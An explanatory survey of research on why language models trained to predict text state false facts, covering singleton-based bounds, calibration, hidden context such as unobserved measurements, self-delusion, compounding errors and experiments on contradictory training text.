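Models may state false dates because writers always state dates. Adding examples of writers admitting ignorance would lower the error rate over all responses, but not the share of stated dates that are false. Suppose the million examples above, with their 300,000 singletons, are joined by another million in which someone answers a question about the same people's birthdays with "I don't know". The singleton share falls to 15%, and the overall error rate falls with it. But a calibrated model now abstains half the time, and about 30% of the dates it does state are still false.

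The added examples teach the model how often writers abstain, which is unrelated to what the model has seen. When a question is missing from its sample, the calibrated learner that Kalai and colleagues construct abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

A model could instead avoid errors by saying "I don't know" exactly when its sample has no answer, but its log loss would be higher. Suppose writers give the date half the time and otherwise say "I don't know". For an unknown person, the best forecast puts 50% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the days of the year, for an expected loss of 3.64 nats. Putting 99% on "I don't know" and spreading 1% over the days of the year raises the expected loss to 5.26 nats.

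### An experiment with controlled frequencies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton share directly. They tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton share and falls as miscalibration increases, as the theorem suggests. They did not check the inequality itself, because the exact coefficients fluctuated a great deal between models and data sets.

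In one set of experiments, Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before, on true records from the film database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They sampled 10,000 training examples for each model, repeating some records more than others according to a heavy-tailed distribution whose shape they could adjust. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any record not in the true set counted as a hallucination. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

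A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton share of 100% is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton share. But a bigram model can also join one film's director to another film's genre because its context is so short. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer contexts memorized better and hallucinated less, although the relationship among hallucination rate, miscalibration and singleton share stayed the same.

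They then fine-tuned (trained further) four transformers, two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

To raise miscalibration while holding the singleton share fixed, Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training data. For the smaller T5, with a singleton share of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high.

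This 40% is the headline result, but it did not carry over to GPT-2. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect in any of the four models. Today's chatbots are built more like GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right, than like T5, which has a separate network for reading its input. These results are consistent with the theorem, which only sets a lower bound on the error rate at a given level of miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model can still make many errors.

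Where repetition did work, Miao and Kearns think this was because it made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generated uncertain ones less often. That moves the model partway toward the training-set minimizer. They warn that such a model may state the repeated facts too often. The experiments support the qualitative link between singletons and hallucination, but they used small models and rigidly formatted text, and some involved fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two reviewers.

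### Limited models and imperfect training

Some errors come from the limits of the model rather than from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", for which the valid endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, here "out of", so it must assign the same probabilities after both openings. If it gives "her mind" 70% and "his mind" 30%, it is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He". Averaged over the two openings, its error rate is 50% however it divides the probability between the two endings, and more training text cannot lower it.

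Large models have subtler limits. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 each time, and other leading models did no better. The model receives the word as multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a poor model for this task.

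Kalai and Vempala explain invented references to books and articles in a similar way. These are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have paid fines for citing cases that did not exist. Few academic publications should appear only once in the training text, because a paper is usually listed on its author's web page, in indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. The singleton theorem therefore gives no reason to expect these errors. They suggest that models lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else, and that a database built from the same training text would be more reliable.

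Training can also fail to find a solution that the network can represent. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed this with a simple puzzle in their 2024 paper *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The model receives the edges of a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node, and the end of one path. It must write out that path, starting from the center. Only the first step is hard, because it requires tracing the path back from its end.

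During training, however, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, so it can get every step after the first right by looking up which edge leaves the previous node. Once it has learned this shortcut, predicting those steps no longer helps it learn to plan the first one. On new graphs of the same kind, the trained models chose the right path about as often as random guessing would. Models did learn the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the path was written from its end back to the center.

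### Which errors shrink as loss falls

In the trigram, letter-counting and path examples, the context determines the right answer, so the lowest possible loss on the deciding token is zero. A model that guesses between two options has a loss of at least 0.69 nats there. These errors must disappear as a model approaches the population minimum, at least in contexts common enough to affect the average. Some may persist in practice because no feasible program can avoid them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key.

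For a stranger's birthday, however, the population minimizer predicts the right date with a loss near zero, while a learner whose sample doesn't contain the date can do no better than 5.9 nats, the loss from spreading its forecast evenly over the year. Bigger networks and better training cannot lower that loss. A model can therefore reach the lowest loss its sample allows and still state false dates at about the singleton rate.

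Recent measurements show loss falling quickly. OpenAI's models had a log loss of about 0.91 at the time of GPT-4 and have since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of figures Pachocki published. At 0.8, a model typically gives the next token of OpenAI's code a probability of 45%, up from 37% for GPT-3.5. According to Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organization METR, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since then. Loss also falls on the curve Kaplan published for Anthropic's models.

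The cause of the bend in OpenAI's curve is open to dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is mostly catching up and may not last. gw presents this as the default hypothesis rather than an established fact.

Either way, these curves are little evidence of how well models learn arbitrary facts. If a thousand-token document contains one birthday that a model has to guess, the guess adds 0.006 nats per token to its loss. At the recent pace, OpenAI's models improve by that much in two weeks. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI measures loss on code, but it shows that a model could get much better at prediction without learning any new birthdays. Most of the improvement presumably comes from learning regularities.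 Pachocki writes that a model with a log loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, a subject in which rules determine what is true. Even those results come partly from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says teaches models to solve science problems.

### Does the fault lie with the objective or the sample?

Kalai and colleagues mostly blame the training objective for false output. In 2025 they traced errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and in 2026 they wrote that next-word prediction pushes models toward hallucination even when the training text contains no errors.

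A defender of log loss could reply that if the training text is true, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the model that minimizes log loss never errs. The learner produces false birthdays because it has only a finite sample and so falls short of that optimum. On this view, the theorems are about the limits of learning from samples, and log loss is only the setting in which Kalai and colleagues chose to prove them.

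The reply is correct about the population minimizer, but log loss still contributes to the errors that learners make. A learner with a finite sample will lack some facts, but it need not make statements about them. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system from a calculator and a database of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system has a finite sample and makes no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Log loss penalizes abstaining on an unknown birthday when writers would give a date. So when the training text is true, these errors require both the finite sample and the objective, and changing either one enough would remove them.

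The method of picking tokens also contributes to false output. Greedy decoding doesn't help with a stranger's birthday, since the most likely date is almost as likely to be wrong as any other. But a program that printed a date only when the model gave it a much higher probability than the others, and otherwise abstained, could use the same model with the same log loss and make far fewer errors. The theorems do not rule this out, because they bound the errors in text sampled directly from the model's distribution.

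Other objectives have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues cite work by other theorists showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Any objective that demands full breadth from a finite sample, as log loss does, faces this trade-off between validity and breadth.

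Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it at the cost of calibration. They also note that real text departs from their assumptions because facts overlap, documents contain many facts, and some facts that look arbitrary are partly predictable. For instance, if people named Noel were more likely to be born in December, a learner could guess their birthdays better than by choosing uniformly at random. They concede that such departures might push the true minimum hallucination rate below their bound. Their definition of calibration also applies to the facts a text expresses, regardless of wording, so calibration is intractable to measure for many models. This makes it hard to check how close a large model comes to the bound on real web text.

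## Statements whose truth depends on what the writer knew

In their theorems, Kalai and colleagues classify each text as either valid or an error, regardless of who produces it. This works for "Paris is the capital of France" but not for "the patient's temperature was 38.9", which was true when a nurse read it off a thermometer and may be false when a model writes the same words about another patient. The web has many such sentences, in product reviews, travel diaries, bug reports and match reports, where people describe what they have just seen.

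In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues concede that the prompt and the response are not always enough to identify an error. For example, a user might ask about phones, meaning land lines, and get an answer about cellphones. Their definition of error leaves such cases out, and they suggest that later work could add a "hidden context" to the model. The hidden context in their example is what the user meant, whereas in the nurse's note it is what the writer observed, which affects whether a perfect predictor of true text makes errors.

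### A perfect predictor of accurate notes

In a hypothetical hospital, all notes on patients with a cough begin with the same words. Every note is accurate, and nurses round each temperature to one of four values. Some notes go on to report pneumonia.

| Temperature in the note | Share of all notes | Share of these notes that report pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 37.0 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 38.0 | 30% | 10% |
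| 38.9 | 20% | 50% |
| 39.5 | 10% | 60% |

Write h for the temperature the nurse observed and x for what the note gives. Then

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h), summed over the possible temperatures h.

This is the formula for a mixture of authors, with an observed fact in place of the author. Nurses write down what they read, so P(x | h) is one when x matches h and zero otherwise. The population minimizer therefore gives "38.9" a probability of 20%, the share of patients who have that temperature.

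Suppose someone now uses the model to write a note for a new patient whose temperature nobody has taken. The model samples a temperature independently of the patient's real one, so the two match with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30%. The other 70% of such notes are false, even though every training note was true and the model's loss is as low as it can be. Greedy decoding always gives 37.0, which is wrong for 60% of patients.

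The lowest possible loss on this patient's temperature reading is 1.28 nats. Neither more data nor a bigger network can reduce it, because no number of notes about other patients would contain this one's temperature. A stranger's birthday is different, because enough additional text would eventually contain it.

The model's probabilities are calibrated both about what the text will say and about what is true, so a doctor who saw all four would have a sensible forecast. The falsehood appears when a program picks one value and prints it as if someone had read it from a thermometer.

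### Writing as if one had looked

In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that this happens whenever a model imitates people who have information it lacks. Gao was writing about behavior cloning, which trains a program to assign the highest possible likelihood to what human experts did in recorded demonstrations. On this view, prompting GPT-3 to do a task is also behavior cloning, and the demonstrations are all the relevant text on the web.

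Writers act on things their text does not mention. For example, a nurse who has just read the thermometer doesn't ask anyone for the patient's temperature. A model that imitates the nurse will ask just as rarely, even though it hasn't seen the reading. It must then continue the note without knowing the temperature, and its best forecast is an average over everything the nurse might have observed, weighted by how common each observation is.

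By the formula above, drawing x from P(x) gives the same distribution of outputs as drawing a fact h from P(h) and then drawing x from P(x | h), though the network need not go through these two steps internally. Sampling from the average is therefore equivalent, in its output, to inventing an observation and then writing what a person who had really made it would write. Nurses who have a reading have no reason to hedge, so the network states the invented reading without a hedge too.

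As with birthdays, admissions of ignorance in the training text don't make a perfect predictor truthful. If nurses write "not recorded" for 5% of patients, the predictor writes it equally often, and about two thirds of its notes (70% of the remaining 95%) still give a false temperature.

Gao was especially worried that the model gives no sign when it fills in missing information. People who try to put every relevant fact into the prompt are bound to leave something out, because they take so much for granted. The same problem arises when the model lacks a skill that the writer had. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that imitates the expert rarely uses one either, even if its own arithmetic is poor. Gao therefore expected the problem to persist in superhuman models, and proposed reward training as a cure, since a model earns less reward when it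 misjudges how confident to be.

### Treating an invented fact as evidence

Once the model has picked 38.9 as the temperature, it uses that number to predict the rest of the note. In real notes, 38.9 is good evidence of pneumonia, so the model raises the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 50%. But the model picked the number at random, so it adds no new information about the patient.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew. When the model watches the expert play, it gives each box a 50% chance beforehand, and once the expert has chosen, it is correctly certain of a prize. But if the model chooses, it picks a box at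 random and is still certain of a prize, when the real chance is one half.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box chosen. If the expert chose, P(θ = a | a) = 1. If the model chose, the correct probability is P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2, where do(a) is notation from causal inference meaning that somebody set the choice without regard to θ. The model uses the first probability in both cases because its training text contains only the expert's choices.

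The error can also outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They had a model imitate this expert in three runs of twenty rounds. In one run, the model played the same wrong machine in 19 rounds and won only five times. In another, it mostly played a different wrong machine. When they had it learn only from the payouts, and not from its own choices, it was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs.

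The model gets stuck because even a losing play on machine 3 doubles the odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best. The model treats its own choice as the expert's, and the expert would pick machine 3 60% of the time if it were the best but 10% of the time if machine 1 were, so each play multiplies the odds by six. A loss divides them by only three, because machine 3 fails to pay 25% of the time if it is the best and 75% of the time if machine 1 is.

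A chatbot conversation has the same structure. The user's words are evidence about what the user knows and wants, while the model's earlier words are not, but a model trained only to predict text treats both as evidence. Ortega and colleagues say that more data or a more expressive model does not remove this bias, so it applies to the population minimizer too. Their method for removing it requires an expert to show what they would have done at each point the model reaches, including points it reaches by mistake, which recorded text can't provide. They add that the effect is negligible when the rest of the context reveals the hidden facts. For example, a model can copy the patient's temperature from a chart in its prompt instead of inventing one.

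Reading the generated notes would not expose the problem. Pneumonia appears in 20% of them and goes with high temperatures, just as in the real ones. Each generated note would be a plausible and consistent record of some patient, but not of the patient who has just arrived.

### Compounding in real models

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that models build on their own errors. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. Both models answered yes or no in their first token more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem. When the researchers showed them their own false explanations in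 a new session, ChatGPT recognized 67% as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models therefore made most of these false claims because the claims fit an answer already in the text, not because the models lacked the knowledge.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how errors follow one another in long factual answers. Qwen3 models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and a checker with web search labeled each claim as supported or unsupported. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely.

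The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is, because the larger model made unsupported claims less often after both supported and unsupported claims, and only the ratio between the two rates grew. After a supported claim, the rate fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying these by the ratios gives rates of roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

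The ratio also does not prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti tried to rule out hard topics as the explanation by looking only at answers that contained both kinds of claim. But a biography might cover a famous career and an obscure childhood, and two false claims in a row about the childhood could both come from ignorance. Better evidence comes from an experiment that used a stronger model, after the first fabrication, to discourage tokens to which the two models gave unusually different probabilities. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. Some of that improvement may reflect the stronger model's better knowledge, and Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve.

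*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a better-controlled test, in which the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's record of its own earlier turns on a long task. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. The model's ignorance can't explain this pattern, because the researchers chose the number of mistakes.

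But errors do not always spread. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. About 28% of the continuations carried the error through to a wrong answer, 27% corrected it, and 45% reached the right answer without using or correcting it. This fits the condition Ortega's group gives. A reasoning problem usually contains the information needed to solve it, so the model has better evidence than the inserted error, whereas the hospital note contains no other evidence against an invented temperature.

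These experiments are only indirect evidence about a perfect predictor. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Qwen3 models had all been through post-training, which could either reduce or increase compounding.

### When the model could work out more than the writer

Sometimes the writer knows less than the model. Suppose a parent on a web forum describes a child's rash and wonders what it is. A model trained on medical textbooks might work out that it is very probably scarlet fever. But if most parents go on to guess that it is an allergy, a perfect predictor gives "allergy" the higher probability. Gao pointed out that such a model would gather information and then discard it, making its decision as poor as the human's. Gao thought this less dangerous than invented facts, though it could lead people to underestimate what a model can do.

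The researcher Beren Millidge extended the point to unsolved problems in 2025. Suppose a model had worked out how to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and somebody typed "The solution to alignment is:". The real solution would be a very bad prediction of the next words, because people constantly write that alignment is unsolved. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 has the same problem as Sutskever's imaginary sage, because on today's web such an opening probably comes from a discussion of prompting or an eccentric forum. Training the model on questions and answers changes whose text it predicts, but the people who wrote those answers didn't know the solution either.

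Millidge also suggests that a lower loss could make the problem worse. Children learning English say "goed" before they learn the exceptions to the "-ed" rule. A partly trained model might likewise generalize beyond its training text in useful ways, then lose this ability as it fits the text more exactly.

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus took a much more optimistic view. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* summarizes Janus as saying that GPT is a simulator, which plays out how a text would go the way physics plays out events. Janus argues that a system able to predict everybody must be more capable than anybody it predicts. On this view, the limit on what one can learn from a body of text is everything the texts jointly imply about the world, rather than what their best author knew. Janus cites the Decision Transformer, a network that learned from random behavior but could still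 be made to perform as well as the best systems of its kind.

Astral Codex Ten also retells a story from Janus about a user who asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart answer. The story illustrates how a model's first answer can fall short of the best one it could produce, though a single anecdote is weak evidence and such a prompt can't give the model information it lacks.

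Millidge and Janus disagree less than it seems. Janus accepts that GPT's training favors realism over truth, and that the knowledge in a model may be hard to extract. Millidge accepts that models probably contain some discoveries that nobody has extracted yet. For example, a model trained on millions of hospital notes might estimate a patient's unmeasured temperature from other symptoms better than any nurse could, though it would still be a poor substitute for a thermometer. But if the notes recorded nurses' guesses instead of measurements, the model would reproduce those guesses rather than its own better estimate.

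Millidge and Janus differ on how much can be learned about the world from text. Millidge argues that many hypotheses may fit the same text, so even an ideal reasoner would remain uncertain, which is why scientists run experiments. Millidge's argument is stronger on the question of what a perfect minimizer would write, because such a model by definition continues each opening as its writers would. Janus's claim is mainly about the abilities a model needs to do that.

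### How much of the guarantee survives

A perfect predictor of true text is free of errors under the definitions of Kalai and colleagues, which ignore the circumstances of a statement. One way to add the hidden context they mention is to call a pair (x, h) valid when the statement x is true in the situation h. An accurate source produces only valid pairs. A model that can't observe h draws its statement independently of the reader's actual situation, and if each situation has exactly one true statement, then

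error rate = 1 − Σ P(h)², summed over the situations h that the context leaves open.

For the hospital notes this is 70%. It is zero only when the context leaves a single possibility. So a perfect predictor of true text makes no errors on matters that its context determines, but it can make many on others. For example, any context is enough to determine the capital of France, but a name determines a birthday only if it identifies one person, which a common name like John Smith does not.

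When a doctor reads a generated note as a record of the new patient, the note is wrong 70% of the time. A defender of the original claim could answer that the note describes no actual patient and so is no more false than a line in a novel, but that defense doesn't apply once the doctor reads it as a record.

This kind of error arises because log loss rewards writing as an observer would, and people then use the model where it has observed nothing. The error doesn't depend on false training text or a shortage of data. Giving the model the missing observation removes the conflict between telling the truth and predicting the text, without changing the objective. If the prompt includes the patient's chart, for example, the true temperature is also the best prediction of what the nurse would write.

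## Experiments that train models on contradictory text

The population minimizer reproduces the proportions of true and false statements in its source, but a real network might not. This is hard to check with web text because nobody knows how often any given falsehood appears in it. Some researchers have therefore written or altered training text so that they know how much of it is false, and measured what models learn from it.

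### Problems with two solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. For example, the correct solution for simplifying 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and then subtracts 4x, which leaves 2x + 15.

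Krestnikov compared two kinds of error, using two bodies of text in which half of the solutions are wrong. In one, each wrong solution contains a random slip. In the other, a single false rule produces all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type. For instance, if the false rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the wrong solution turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5. A model can learn to predict what the false rule will produce, but it can't predict a random slip.

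In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained GPT-2-style networks with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, four times at each size. Later runs used the Qwen3 architecture and went up to 3.08 billion parameters. All of the models were trained from scratch, so the training text was their only source of mathematics.

### Why pairwise comparisons exaggerate

Researchers usually measure a model's preference for the truth by comparing the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose there are ten possible errors, and a model gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each error, matching how often they occur. The model has no preference for the truth, since half of its probability is on errors, but the correct solution wins every comparison because it is ten times as likely as any single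 error.

Krestnikov's alternative adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have written for a problem:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(error i)], summed over the possible errors i.

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. Each problem had 12 possible errors on average when the errors were random slips, but only one when they followed a consistent false rule. The table compares the two measures.

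| Parameters | Share of the correct solution, random errors | Pairs in which the correct solution beats one random error | Share of the correct solution, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, the 86-million-parameter model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. That is 9 points above the 50% expected from copying, whereas the model scores 37 points above chance in the pairwise comparison. For the smaller models, the pairwise comparison shows a strong preference for the truth, but the share of probability on the correct solution shows no preference.

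Small models give a little probability to many strings that never occurred in training, and this adds up when the measure sums over a dozen of them. The very low shares in the first rows therefore don't mean that small models are biased toward errors. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on related problems with no errors, where the share should be 100%. The model with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%, but the one with 3.5 million scored only 64.1%.

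None of the models, at any size, favored the truth over a consistent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions are slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to 46.7–49.3%. In a second set of texts, where each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the largest of these models scored 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a consistent rule.

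### How far the models are from the optimum

The population minimizer would score 50% on all of these texts, because half of the solutions are correct. The result for the consistent rule therefore matches the proof. The 59% for random errors departs from the lowest possible loss, and happens to do so in the direction of the truth.

On the choice between a right and a wrong solution, a model that gives the right one 59% has an expected loss only 0.016 nats higher than one that gives it 50%, so training does little to remove the difference. The difference may also be partly an artifact, because the share excludes any probability that the model gives to strings the program could never have written. A model that gave 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the errors the program could have written and 15% to other strings would also score 59%.

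The size of the effect may depend on the network's design. On problems that Krestnikov had kept out of training, a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters averaged 51.2% against random errors over two runs, one of which scored 50.1%. A Qwen3-style model of almost the same size scored 56.8%. Both had the same objective, so any real difference must come from how the two networks learn. Qwen3-style models from that size up to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5% and 56.8%. These runs used less than half as much text as the training set contained, so they provide little evidence about where a model would end up if it kept approaching the minimum.

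The kind of error matters more under greedy decoding. With 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained on errors that followed a consistent rule solved 35.5%. The gap appeared at every model size. Random errors divide the probability among different wrong answers, as differing mistakes do when a model outperforms the authors it imitates. Greedy decoding from a perfect predictor would always give the correct solution on the random-error text, but on the consistent-rule text the correct and incorrect solutions would be equally likely.

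### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title comes from an idea about compression. A model with lower log loss can encode the same text in fewer bits, so training a language model amounts to searching for a compact description of its text. Correct mathematics follows a few rules, while random errors have to be memorized one at a time. Krestnikov had therefore proposed that training favors the truth because the truth compresses better, and that training should disfavor a false system more strongly the more complicated that system is.

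Two experiments seemed to support this. In the first, the wrong solutions came from several false rules, and the program chose one at random for each problem. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two, the correct solution won 79% of pairwise comparisons, up from 47%. But its share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had split the errors between two wrong solutions, so the correct solution beat each one more easily.

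The second experiment used one false rule for multiplication, which added a number from a fixed table to the correct product. Krestnikov made the rule more complicated by lengthening the table from 1 entry to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one error in the text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all the errors the table could produce fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The model had not learned the longer tables, so it spread its probability over their entries, which looked like a preference for the truth on the narrower measure.

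Krestnikov accordingly withdrew the claim that models resist more complicated false systems more strongly. The latest version of the paper also retracts two other claims. The first was that consistent errors push the correct solution below chance, an effect that turned out to be due to the length of the solutions. The second was that models of every size prefer truth to random errors. The paper now presents compression only as the motivation for the experiments.

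The results for the one-entry table mean that consistency can't be the only thing that matters. The table always adds the same number to the product, so it is as consistent as a false rule can be, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every size. Krestnikov points out that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but has no measured explanation.

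### Errors that a model can learn to predict

A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were while keeping the list of possible errors the same, at about 17 per problem. In every version, half of the text was correct. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error the program wrote, a pattern a network can learn. In another, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, through a formula that none of the models learned. The table gives the correct answer's share on new problems. For comparison, it includes a version with a single false rule, and so only one possible error per problem.

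| How the program chose the error | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By a single false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No errors in the text | 97.2% | 99.0% |

A perfect predictor would favor the correct answer 50% of the time in every version that contains errors. The models favored it more often than that when they couldn't predict the error, and less often when the error depended on a single digit. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the rate rose back to about 49%.

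The correct answer was still more likely than the specific error in the text, so the result doesn't show that a learnable falsehood beats the truth. When only those two answers are compared, the correct one had a share of about 65% at 474 million parameters. Together, the two figures imply that the model gave roughly 43% to the correct answer, 24% to the error that the digit picks out, and the remaining third to errors that the digit rules out. Krestnikov offers two explanations: the models may have shifted toward the false system, or they may have been less sure of the correct answer. The saved data can't separate these, but the large share given to other errors fits the second somewhat better, because a model that had shifted toward the false system should concentrate on the error that the system produces.

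Krestnikov concludes that these models fail to filter out "consistent or learnable false structure, not falsehood as such." Popular myths have this structure. People who repeat the superstition about breaking a mirror nearly all say it brings seven years of bad luck, so a model can predict the myth as easily as a fact. A typing error in a date is much harder to predict.

### When falsehoods outnumber the truth

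Krestnikov also varied the proportions of correct and false solutions. A consistent false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem, so a pairwise comparison is fair. The smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, preferred the false solution as follows.

| Share of training solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model prefers the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
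| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

A perfect predictor would follow the majority more consistently than the small models did. If 60% of solutions follow the false rule, it would assign the false solution a probability of 60% on every problem and so rank it above the correct one in essentially every pair. The small models chose the correct solution in 28% of pairs because their estimates are noisy, and better prediction would remove those cases.

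Random errors influenced the models less than their number would suggest. When the text contained four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in the text would have given the correct solution a probability of 20%, but models with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%. Part of the gap came from differences in length, and among solutions of equal length the figure was 31.4%. The models still exceeded the frequency of correct solutions in the text by at least as much as they did when right and wrong solutions were equally common.

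To test whether these results hold for ordinary prose, Krestnikov altered 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One version replaced each name consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of real and altered paragraphs preferred the real version of a new paragraph in 46–49% of pairs, so they had no preference for the truth either. Another version changed each name at random. Models trained with that version preferred the real paragraph in 70% of pairs, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this because random replacement produces far too many possible errors to list.

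Little else in the text of these experiments depends on the false systems, whereas on the web a false rule of algebra would conflict with engineering manuals and bank statements. Krestnikov tried a version in which the problems with a consistent false rule also contained verification steps that linked them to other kinds of problem. The correct solution then won 70.9% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. These pairwise figures come without the corrected measure, so they may be inflated. They suggest that a model is less likely to favor a falsehood when other text bears on it, which is a reason for caution in applying the other results to the web.

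### Truthful and untruthful agents

Krestnikov's text doesn't indicate who wrote each solution, but web text usually contains clues about its author. In their paper on personas, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial language in which each line consists of a named author (called an "agent"), an invented operator, two numbers and a result. Every operator has two interpretations. For example, an operator might mean addition under one interpretation and subtraction under the other, so that 3 and 2 give either 5 or 1. The researchers picked one interpretation of each operator at random and called it true. Truthful agents use the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20%.

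The researchers then trained small transformers on statements by seven agents, A to G, about four operators. Agents A, B and C used all four operators. The other four used only three, and ranged from D, who was untruthful on all three, to G, who was truthful on all three. After training, they asked the models for statements by D, E, F and G about the fourth operator. In one setup, A and B were truthful on everything and C was untruthful on everything, so that truthful agents formed a recognizable group. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful on only two of the operators, with little overlap between agents.

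With a recognizable group, the models extended G's record to the fourth operator, generating mostly true statements for G and mostly false ones for D. Without such a group, there was no clear pattern, and the models tended to generate false statements even for G. They followed the agent whose record most resembled G's, and that agent happened to use the false interpretation of the fourth operator.

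In both setups, the training text included the true interpretation of every operator. A model can therefore be trained on every truth and still have no general tendency to be truthful. It develops that tendency only if the same authors are right about many things and it has some way to recognize them.

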